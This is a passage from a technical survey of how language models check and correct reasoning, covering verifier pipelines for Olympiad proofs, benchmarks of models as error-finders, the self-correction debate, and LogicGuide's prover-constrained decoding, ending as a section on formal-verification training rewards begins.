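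### Letting Python do the checking

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier should ideally translate each deduction into a formal system and check it there. They tried a partial version of this on MATH, using GPT-4 and a Python interpreter. GPT-4 breaks the problem into smaller questions, sketches an answer to each, and writes code to test the sketch. The interpreter runs the code, and GPT-4 uses the output in later steps.

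The version with a code interpreter solved 72.2% of a 500-problem subset. Cumulative Reasoning without code solved 54.2%, or 58.0% when the model also received its earlier answers as hints. Much of that difference comes from the interpreter doing calculations for the model, rather than from checking. ToRA, an earlier method that also runs code, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 60.8% in Zhang and colleagues' own run. On the hardest problems the gap was smaller, 52.2% against 46.3%.

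An interpreter calculates a sum instead of judging whether it looks plausible, so this kind of verifier comes much closer to meeting the theorem's assumption. But it calculates only what the code specifies, and the model still writes the code. With the polynomial, a line that multiplied out the three factors would have exposed the −66, but only if the model had included it.

### From single statements to Olympiad proofs

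Two years later, Huang and Yang (2025) successfully used a similar arrangement on much harder problems. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, one model was both solver and verifier for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires full proofs. They ran the pipeline separately on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools.

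1. The model writes a solution. The prompt tells it to report a partial result if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a new prompt, the model acts as a grader. It goes through the solution step by step and lists every problem in a bug report.
4. An optional review removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the program returns to step 3.
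6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and rejects one that keeps failing with serious errors.

Step 2 exists partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft. A second call gave it more tokens to continue.

The grader classifies problems as critical errors or justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument, such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1.) The grader then skips everything that depends on the error and checks only the independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The grader treats such a step as true and continues. The prompt also forbids the grader to repair anything.

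This loop drafts and checks a whole proof each time, rather than building up a pool of approved statements as Cumulative Reasoning does. A failed check produces an explanation that the model can use in the next draft, whereas the verifier in Cumulative Reasoning returned only "True" or "False".

With each of the three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. (The paper gives this as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) The evaluation group MathArena had generated 32 solutions per problem with each model, let the model pick its best, and had people grade that choice. GPT-5 scored highest at 38.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.6% and Grok-4 at 21.4%. The difference between the two sets of scores can't be attributed to the loop alone, because Huang and Yang could rerun their pipeline until it produced a solution, and they support their score by publishing the proofs but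 cite no outside grader. In the first experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro also received a general hint on two problems, to use induction on one and analytic geometry on the other. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

Better evidence comes from a contest for university students held after the code was public. MathArena itself ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a score of 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. Without the pipeline, the same model scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd.

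Huang and Yang did not measure how reliable their verifier was. Their impression from long use was that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged trivial gaps. The five-check rule is designed for a verifier like that. If the checks are independent, an error that each check misses 20% of the time gets past all five only 0.03% of the time. False alarms become more common, since a sound proof that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. If the model consistently fails to recognize a certain error, though, five checks may be no better than one.

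No version of the pipeline solved Problem 6, which involves covering a grid with tiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

### What stronger models changed

The biggest change since GPT-3.5 is that models can now usefully check a whole solution at once. With gpt-3.5-turbo, researchers had to split the reasoning into small pieces before checking it. Huang and Yang's grader reads an entire Olympiad proof, and its reports are good enough to guide the next draft.

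Stronger models also needed less outside help. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved the same five problems that year and scored 35 out of 42 points, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a Chinese company's model got full marks a year later.

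Checking still mattered for models that could already find the answers. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a loop similar to Huang and Yang's, run with Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 problems. The model's first attempts reached correct final answers but lost marks for errors and gaps in the derivations. Other groups built systems with separate components for generating and checking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists DeepSeekMath-V2, which has a trained generator, a trained verifier and a third model that checks the verifier, and Aletheia, a research agent with one part each for generating, verifying and revising.

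*Magenta* (2026) checks solutions with Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows its rules. Other models translate the solution into Lean and try to prove it there, and if they fail, the solver tries again. With this loop, a 7-billion-parameter model solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad after an average of 5.7 rounds of correction. On AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, the same model needed about five rounds per problem, while a 375-billion-parameter model needed two. Even when Lean had accepted the proof and the final answer was right, the explanation in ordinary language did not always match what Lean had checked.

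## Direct tests of language models as checkers of reasoning

Researchers mostly judged the pipelines of 2022 and 2023 by the accuracy of their final answers. This is a poor measure of the checker, because accuracy also depends on how often the model makes mistakes and whether it can produce a correct alternative. Late in 2023, several groups tested checking directly by giving models reasoning with known errors and counting how many the models found.

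### Judging single steps

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested the smallest possible unit, a single inference with its premises written out. Their dataset, FALLACIES, covers 232 types of fallacy from reference books. Each type has ten fallacious and ten correct steps, which makes 4,640 in all. GPT-4 drafted the fallacious steps and human experts revised them. The experts then changed each one as little as possible to make it correct. One pair is about the pinna, the visible part of the ear:

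- Fallacious: If you have a pinna, you can hear. You have no pinna. So you cannot hear.
- Correct: If you have no pinna, you cannot hear. You have no pinna. So you cannot hear.

The first step commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Its rule covers only people who have a pinna, so it implies nothing about people who don't. The second step is valid, although its first premise is false. The two steps share a topic and a conclusion, so a checker can tell them apart only by following the logic.

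Each model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a step was correct, with no worked examples. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 81.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.7%, while guessing would score 50%. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.1% on formal fallacies, which are errors of logical structure like the one above, and 87.9% on informal fallacies, which are errors of content, such as an irrelevant premise. The formal fallacy score is more relevant to a deduction pipeline. GPT-4 did about equally well on both types.

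The informal labels are also more debatable. One step in the dataset starts from the premises that people often see grebos (members of a British youth subculture) during rainstorms and that rainstorms cause floods. The version labeled correct concludes that grebos can be seen during floods. GPT-4 rejected this inference, as a strict logician might.

gpt-3.5-turbo's score also depended on the wording of the question. When Hong and colleagues asked whether a step contained a fallacy, so that "Yes" now meant the step was wrong, its accuracy fell to 55.4%. GPT-4 still scored 86.6%. Adding a definition of the fallacy in question lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score to 75.4%. When it had to name the type of fallacy from the list of 232, it was right 17.3% of the time.

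### From one step to a whole argument

Checking a long argument takes many verdicts, and Hong and colleagues point out that a checker's errors compound just as reasoning errors do. Ten independent verdicts are all correct only about 12% of the time at 81% accuracy (0.81¹⁰), and about 27% of the time at GPT-4's 87.7%.

This is not the probability that a valid ten-step proof passes. Accuracy on FALLACIES averages two rates, the share of correct steps that the checker accepts and the share of fallacious steps that it rejects. Only the first matters for a valid proof. Two checkers with the same 81% accuracy can therefore behave very differently:

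| | Accepts 95% of correct steps, rejects 67% of flawed ones | Accepts 67% of correct steps, rejects 95% of flawed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Valid ten-step proof passes | 60% | 2% |
| Ten-step proof with one flawed step passes | 21% | 0.1% |

The first checker lets through a fifth of the flawed proofs, and the second rejects almost everything.

The value of a verdict also depends on how often the reasoning is right, as with Natural Program. If only 5% of steps are flawed and a checker classifies both sound and flawed steps correctly 81% of the time, only about 18% of the steps it rejects will be flawed. A pipeline that discards a chain at the first rejection would mostly discard good reasoning.

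### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. The checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The errors are not subtle. In one solution, the model leaves out one of the four words it is sorting. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

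| Method | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 10.4% | 39.8% |
| Yes or no for each step | 14.8% | 52.9% |
| Written reasoning for each step | 14.3% | 43.4% |

When given whole solutions, gpt-3.5-turbo seems to have approved nearly all of them, as it did in Ling and colleagues' tests. It scored 11.3% on word sorting and 2.0% on logical deduction. Those are exactly the shares of solutions without a mistake (34 of 300 and 6 of 300), so a checker that never found an error would have scored the same.

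Checking step by step caught more mistakes but also rejected more sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call is another chance to flag an error that isn't there. Written reasoning gave GPT-4 its best result on tracking objects, 90.7%, and its worst on logical deduction, 10.3%, where plain yes-or-no verdicts scored 67.7%.

Tyen and colleagues tested repair in a separate experiment, using PaLM 2 rather than GPT-3.5. They gave the program the location of the first mistake. The program kept the steps before it, resampled the faulty step up to eight times until the result differed from the original, and then had the model finish the solution from there. For comparison, they ran the same procedure from a random step.

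| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location of the mistake roughly doubled the number of repairs on most tasks and more than tripled it on the brackets task, so finding the mistake was a bottleneck. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location given, so the paper's title overstates how well the models made repairs.

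Whether repair helps overall depends on how many answers are right to begin with. At the rates for tracking objects, repair raises accuracy if the model starts below about 87% and lowers it if the model starts above that. A model that starts at 50% rises to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% falls to 92.8%.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated imperfect error-finders. On most tasks, the gains outweighed the losses once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. The accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo was far below that. For each of the five tasks, they also trained a small classifier on the other four. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 model on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%.

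### The dispute over self-correction

If a model can't find its mistakes, asking it to review its answer shouldn't help much. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using a three-step procedure from earlier work. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again using the review.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from this kind of procedure, but their programs checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once an answer was right. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on gpt-3.5-turbo with and without the key, using GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

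| Dataset | First answer | Up to two rounds, with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

With the answer key, the program stops as soon as the model answers correctly, so the model can never change a right answer to a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, which offers five options, that alone could produce most of the gain. If a program replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options, it would find the right one within two rounds half the time, raising accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%, only slightly below the 89.7% that gpt-3.5-turbo reached.

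Without the answer key, accuracy fell on all three datasets. gpt-3.5-turbo kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one than the reverse.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the prompts caused the failure. The second prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer" and the third told it to improve the answer. Both instructions suggest that the answer is wrong. In one example, gpt-3.5-turbo was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When a neutral prompt asked it to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

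Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Huang and colleagues had used a temperature of 1 for gpt-3.5-turbo. These are Liu and colleagues' results for a later version of the model, after one round of review:

| Dataset | First answer | Huang and colleagues' prompts | Neutral prompts |
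|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.63% | 78.24% | 77.94% |
| CommonSenseQA | 75.92% | 66.34% | 76.00% |
| HotpotQA | 31.00% | 22.00% | 47.00% |
| Average over six datasets | 74.84% | 69.07% | 75.93% |

The neutral prompts clearly did less damage, but the evidence that they improved reasoning is weak. They added four correct answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K and one out of 1,221 on CommonSenseQA. Much of the average gain came from HotpotQA, where the test had only 100 questions.

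Prompt wording explains only part of the disagreement. On CommonSenseQA, the prompts that lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score by 38 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment lowered it by 10 points in Liu and colleagues'. The temperature and model version also differed between the experiments, so either or both could explain the rest of the gap. When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature but kept the neutral prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo's gains turned into losses, while GPT-4 was barely affected. They think this is because gpt-3.5-turbo tended to write its verdict before its reasons, so a single unlucky word choice could decide the outcome.

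The two papers' findings barely differ on GSM8K, where the reasoning takes several steps. A round of review changed gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction, whatever the prompt. Huang and colleagues were right that the model couldn't improve such answers by rereading them, but the large losses on CommonSenseQA came partly from their set-up. Their own tests of GPT-4-Turbo support this. With a prompt that only asked it to verify its answer and explain, the model lost one GSM8K problem out of 200.

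Another objection to self-correction is that every review uses model calls that could have gone to fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a debate in which copies of gpt-3.5-turbo criticised one another's solutions. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

Newer models benefit more from reviewing their own answers, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the most consistent gains on SAT problems, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Such an answer is hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and the model changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

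After self-correction, the same model's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Only 2.5% of the questions were answered correctly both before and after, so the model had abandoned most of its right answers and gained new ones on questions it had first missed. That looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with majority voting, so even where self-correction produced larger gains, it may not be the best use of the extra calls.

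### Errors in a model's own output

Models are also worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

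Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training for long reasoning. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of those in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

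Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces this to training data. A typical example used to train ordinary chat models contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while a typical example in two large datasets for training reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors also reduced the blind spot, by 76.0%.

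These were mostly planted errors. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Sending reasoning to a separate checking call, as Natural Program and Cumulative Reasoning do, should therefore help a little, but models would still miss most of these errors.

### Reasoning models as checkers

Models trained to reason at length are much better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reran BIG-Bench Mistake with several of them. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, located the first mistake in 82.7% of the logical deduction solutions and 88.7% of the bracket solutions, compared with 40.7% and 17.1% for GPT-4 when shown the whole solution. o3's lowest score was 64.3%, on word sorting.

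Tuning a model to reason at length seems to matter on some tasks and not on others. On word sorting, the version of the open model Qwen3-30B tuned this way scored 50.8%, and the version without this tuning scored 2.8%. On arithmetic, both scored about 76%.

Longer reasoning can also produce more false alarms. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), a test of everyday logical fallacies, found that models generally spotted the fallacies but also flagged a lot of sound reasoning as fallacious. In the same test, models without reasoning training, such as Grok-2 and DeepSeek V3, often did better at detection, probably because they read less into each sentence.

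*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on much harder material, complete Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a low reasoning setting, reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The much smaller Qwen3.5-35B reached 76.6%. GPT-4 had also scored 87.7% on FALLACIES in 2023, but it was judging single sentences instead of whole proofs.

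Prompt wording still affects these models' accuracy. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points by making it reject correct proofs. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs.

### What is missing is hardest to see

One reason checkers accept flawed proofs is that they fill the gaps themselves. Naik and colleagues describe a case in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B made up an argument for an unjustified step and passed the proof. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same leniency in checkers that judge one step at a time. In one solution, the checker Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only a single input.

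Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared missing premises with other flaws. They took explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenes and changed each in one way, by leaving out a needed premise or step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. They asked 800 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the reasoning contained an error.

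| Flaw | Caught by people | Caught by models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but noticing an omission requires working out what the argument needed. Repeating the check did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with five calls per explanation, the checker caught every contradiction on all five calls but missed 58% of the omissions on all five.

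More specific prompts caught more omissions. A generic question caught 31% of them, and a prompt that listed the types of error caught 79%. Both wrongly flagged 20% of the clean explanations. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations.

People often leave premises they consider obvious out of moral explanations, so some of the "missed" omissions may not have been flaws. The same doubt applies to *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), which deleted a required step from worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Four small open models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. The prompt asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often reconstruct a missing calculation, so accepting the solution was sometimes reasonable. The largest model flagged 29.3% of the solutions that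 contained an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

Naik and colleagues used models' tendency to fill gaps in proofs as a way to check the proofs. One of their prompts tells the model to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. It is one of 12 that they developed with an automated search, each telling the model to look for errors in a different way. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error with at least one of the 12 prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found the right error in 108.

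Some of the prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so requiring approval from every prompt would have thrown out too many. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set, which makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. This raised the balanced accuracy of the open models by up to 9.1 points. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, extra votes on an identical question had barely helped gpt-3.5-turbo catch more errors, whereas different questions can catch errors that a model would miss every time it was asked the same one.

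## LogicGuide: a prover restricts each inference to valid ones

Most of the checkers described so far judge a step after the model has written it, and they approve many bad ones. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tried to stop the model from writing invalid steps. With their tool, LogicGuide, the model first translates the problem's assumptions into a formal language. Then, each time the model begins an inference, a theorem prover called Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the model can only write a conclusion from that list.

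LogicGuide does this through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and lets the model choose among the rest. If Peano's list contains only "Gary is young" and "Gary is white", a model that has written "Gary is" can continue only with "young" or "white".

### What a guide is

Earlier tools for language models, such as calculators, took an input from the model and returned a single output. A guide returns a set of permitted outputs and leaves the choice to the model. Poesia and colleagues define it as a function

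g : S* → 𝒫(S),

where S is the set of all strings, S* is the set of finite sequences of strings, and 𝒫(S) is the collection of all subsets of S. The function takes the guided strings that the model has written so far and returns the set of strings it may write next. The set therefore changes as the argument grows, because each new conclusion can serve as a premise for others.

The model opens and closes a guided block with double square brackets and writes freely outside it. LogicGuide has six actions:

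- `object` names an entity, such as Gary.
- `prop` names a property, such as being round.
- `relation` names a relation between two entities, such as chasing.
- `axiom` states an assumption, which can be a fact or a rule.
- `goal` states the claim to prove or disprove.
- `infer` draws a conclusion.

For the first five, the guide only makes sure that the formal statement is well formed. For `infer`, it gets the permitted strings from Peano.

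In one ProofWriter problem, gpt-3.5-turbo had to decide whether Gary is quiet. Gary is round, and the rules make round people both young and white, and young, white people not quiet. The model formalised the assumptions and the goal, then wrote three inferences:

1. `infer:(young gary)`
2. `infer:(white gary)`
3. `infer:(not (quiet gary))`

After each conclusion, the model added a sentence in English, such as that Gary is white because all round people are white. The third conclusion needs the first two as premises, so it became available only once the model had derived both. It contradicts the goal, so the model answered "False".

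### Restricting a model through an API

Constrained decoding is straightforward when you run the model locally, as Poesia and colleagues did with LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta. Constraining OpenAI's models was harder. gpt-3.5-turbo did not return token probabilities at the time, but its API accepted token biases, which are numbers that raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. A large enough bias can limit the model to a chosen set of tokens.

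The program let the model write a whole solution without restrictions and then checked it. If it found a violation, it kept the text before the violation, requested one token with biases that allowed only valid continuations, and let the model continue freely. This avoided making a separate call for every token, which applying biases throughout would have required.

This repair was awkward with gpt-3.5-turbo because the chat interface could not resume an unfinished message. Each call started a new message, which the program joined to the previous one. The model usually continued where it had stopped, but sometimes it apologised for the incomplete message. An apology inside a guided block is a violation, so the program had to correct the model again. In one failed run, gpt-3.5-turbo kept inserting "apologize" into a formula. The program abandoned a solution after more than 20 violations, and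 fewer than 0.1% of cases were unrecoverable.

### What the guarantee covers

Every conclusion in an `infer` block follows from the assumptions as the model formalised them. Nothing certifies that those assumptions match the text.

In one problem, a rule said that if something visits the squirrel and it needs the bald eagle, then the squirrel is green. text-davinci-003 formalised the rule so that the visitor is green instead. The goal was to show that the squirrel is green. The model derived that the bald eagle and the cow are green, after which Peano could find no further valid inferences. The model then answered "False", although no formal step supported that answer.

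The guarantee also does not cover the English between the blocks. In another problem, gpt-3.5-turbo had to show that the cow does not need the cat. It correctly inferred `(chases cow cat)`, but translated this as "The cow does not chase the cat." It then inferred that the *squirrel* does not need the cat, described this as a statement about the cow, and declared the goal proved. The answer was right, and two more inferences from `(chases cow cat)` would have proved it, but the model had not made them.

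A program can detect both failures by checking whether Peano has reached the goal. Poesia and colleagues call an answer certified if Peano has reached it. They also suggest putting the final answer in a guided block that opens only after the proof is complete, which would have stopped the model from answering in both examples.

### Results on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter

Poesia and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3), gpt-3.5-turbo and LLaMA 13B on problems that need one to five steps. The ordinary prompts contained four worked examples, but the guided ones had room for only two because the formal statements made them longer. They used only the ProofWriter problems whose statement can be proved or disproved, so guessing would score about 50%.

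With LogicGuide, both OpenAI models were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA. On ProofWriter, their accuracy rose from about chance to about 80%. The gains were largest on long proofs.

LLaMA 13B gained 10 to 20 percentage points on PrOntoQA problems with false statements or fictional categories. It got worse on problems with true statements, which a model can often answer from general knowledge, and on ProofWriter. It often formalised ProofWriter problems inconsistently, for example by writing the same relation in two ways, so Peano could not connect the facts to the rules.

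Formalisation errors rarely produced a false proof. A guided model formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because LLaMA left out a "not" when formalising a ProofWriter problem. More often, the error left the model unable to derive a conclusion. When Peano has no inferences left, the only string it allows is `nothing`, and in 78% of these cases the model responded that the answer could not be determined, although no worked example had shown this response. Without the guide, only gpt-3.5-turbo abstained, in 9% of its answers.

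The other common failure, as in Saparov and He's experiments, was a series of valid steps that did not help answer the question. Peano's list contains every valid inference, including useless ones, and the model still has to choose among them. In one problem, text-davinci-003 had to decide whether Alex is not bitter, given that Alex is a sheep and sheep are bitter. One inference is enough to answer this, but the model first made 13 others, including that Alex is a vertebrate, a snake, a carnivore and a cow.

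The researchers also wrote 60 problems about permissions and duties in managing a calendar. In one, the model must decide whether Bob may suggest another time for a project review. The premises are that the review is short, short events are meetings, Bob's availability for meetings is tentative, and people with tentative availability may suggest another time. LogicGuide raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 61.6% to 80.0% and gpt-3.5-turbo's from 66.7% to 78.3%, a gain of only seven problems.

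### Errors caused by prior beliefs

People and language models both judge arguments partly by how plausible the conclusion is, which psychologists call a content effect. Suppose some librarians are happy and some happy people are healthy. It doesn't follow that some librarians are healthy, since the healthy people may all have other jobs, but readers often accept the argument because its conclusion is plausible.

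Poesia and colleagues expected prior beliefs to interfere less with translating a sentence than with reasoning from it. They tested this on short arguments like the one about librarians. When every conclusion agreed with common sense, the unguided models labeled nearly all the arguments valid, so the best of them, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored 60%. With LogicGuide, both OpenAI models scored nearly perfectly whether the conclusions were plausible, implausible or about made-up things. LLaMA 13B's accuracy rose from near chance to between 60% and 77%. Its remaining mistakes included translating "some X are Y" as "every X is Y".

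The effect did not disappear entirely, because the guide can prevent invalid inferences but can't make the model accept valid ones. In one PrOntoQA problem, gpt-3.5-turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, is a sheep, then wrote that this "contradicts the fact that Sam is a snake" and stopped.

### Training on certified reasoning

Because the model still writes out its reasoning, other models can learn from it. Poesia and colleagues used STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an existing method in which a model solves problems, keeps the solutions with correct answers, and trains on them. This assumes that correct answers usually come from correct reasoning, which is doubtful for true-or-false questions. If a model can prove half the statements and guesses at random on the rest, it will get 75% right, and a third of its correct answers will be guesses.

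They ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, with 200 PrOntoQA problems per round, and varied which solutions the model learned from:

- Training on unguided solutions with correct answers brought no meaningful improvement.
- Training on guided solutions with correct answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of these solutions still ended in a guess after a few valid steps.
- Training only on guided solutions with certified answers raised it to as much as 86%.

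The researchers then tested whether this training helps on problems that are hard to formalise. They fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 120 correct solutions to ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems and tested it, without the guide, on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from law and business school admission tests. The original model scored 52.5%, the model trained on its own unguided solutions scored 58.3%, and the model trained on its own guided solutions scored 65%.

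About half the gain therefore came without the guide. Both fine-tuned models wrote shorter and more direct analyses, whereas the original sometimes rejected every option. The models also differed in substance on one question, which only the model trained on guided solutions answered correctly. In that question, a traveller avoids Southern Airways because of its poor safety record, and the task is to find the fact that most weakens this reasoning. The correct option is that most of the airline's flights, but not the traveller's, use an unusually dangerous airport.

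### When constraints harm reasoning

LogicGuide doesn't constrain what the model writes between inferences. Many other uses of constrained decoding restrict the whole output, such as to a program or formula, and researchers had noticed that this could lower accuracy. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) explained this theoretically.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation per token. If the constraint allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after one token's worth of computation, however large the problem is. Banerjee and colleagues show that this limits it to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links is believed to lie outside TC⁰. PrOntoQA problems have this form, with each rule "every A is a B" acting as a link from A to B. The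 limit no longer applies if the model can write intermediate steps first.

The remedy is to allow any output of the form RG, where R is reasoning and G is an answer in the required format. CRANE lets the model write freely until it produces an opening delimiter, then applies the constraint until the closing one. LogicGuide used the same arrangement two years earlier, but it also enforces valid logic, whereas CRANE mainly enforces correct syntax.

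Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models on word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. CRANE beat ordinary chain of thought by 2 to 10 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE and 29% with either chain of thought or strict constraints. Under strict constraints, eight of the nine models scored within two points of what they scored when answering freely without reasoning. This suggests that strict constraints lowered scores mainly by leaving the models no room to reason.

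Their FOLIO results support this. The task was to translate problems into first-order logic for a prover, and the strict grammar let the model reason in comments. All three models tested scored higher with the strict grammar than with unconstrained chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% with chain of thought, 39.4% with the strict grammar and 46.3% with CRANE.

Later work also attributes most of the accuracy loss to causes other than enforcing a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat afterwards recovered most of the loss, and newer commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 lost little or no accuracy. Small models may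 lose more because, as *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues, following a complicated format takes up a larger share of their capacity.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint on the answer cannot lower the chance of a correct one if the prompt and the reasoning before it stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. With the constraint, the probability of the correct answer y* becomes

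P(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where Z_t is the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step t of the correct answer. No Z_t can exceed 1, so the result is at least P(y*). Suppose the answer is one token long and the model gives 60% to the correct token, 30% to a wrong but permitted one, and 10% to forbidden ones. The constraint raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%.

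The proof doesn't extend to constraints on the reasoning itself, such as LogicGuide's. Nguyen and colleagues show that such constraints can help or harm, depending on which lines of reasoning they remove. LogicGuide removes invalid ones, which should help, but if an assumption is mistranslated, it can also remove every route to the right answer, as it did with the green squirrel.

### Formal verification as a training reward

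Two systems from 2026 use a prover during training instead of restricting the model as it writes. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the better attempts. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so it has the same weakness as STaR.

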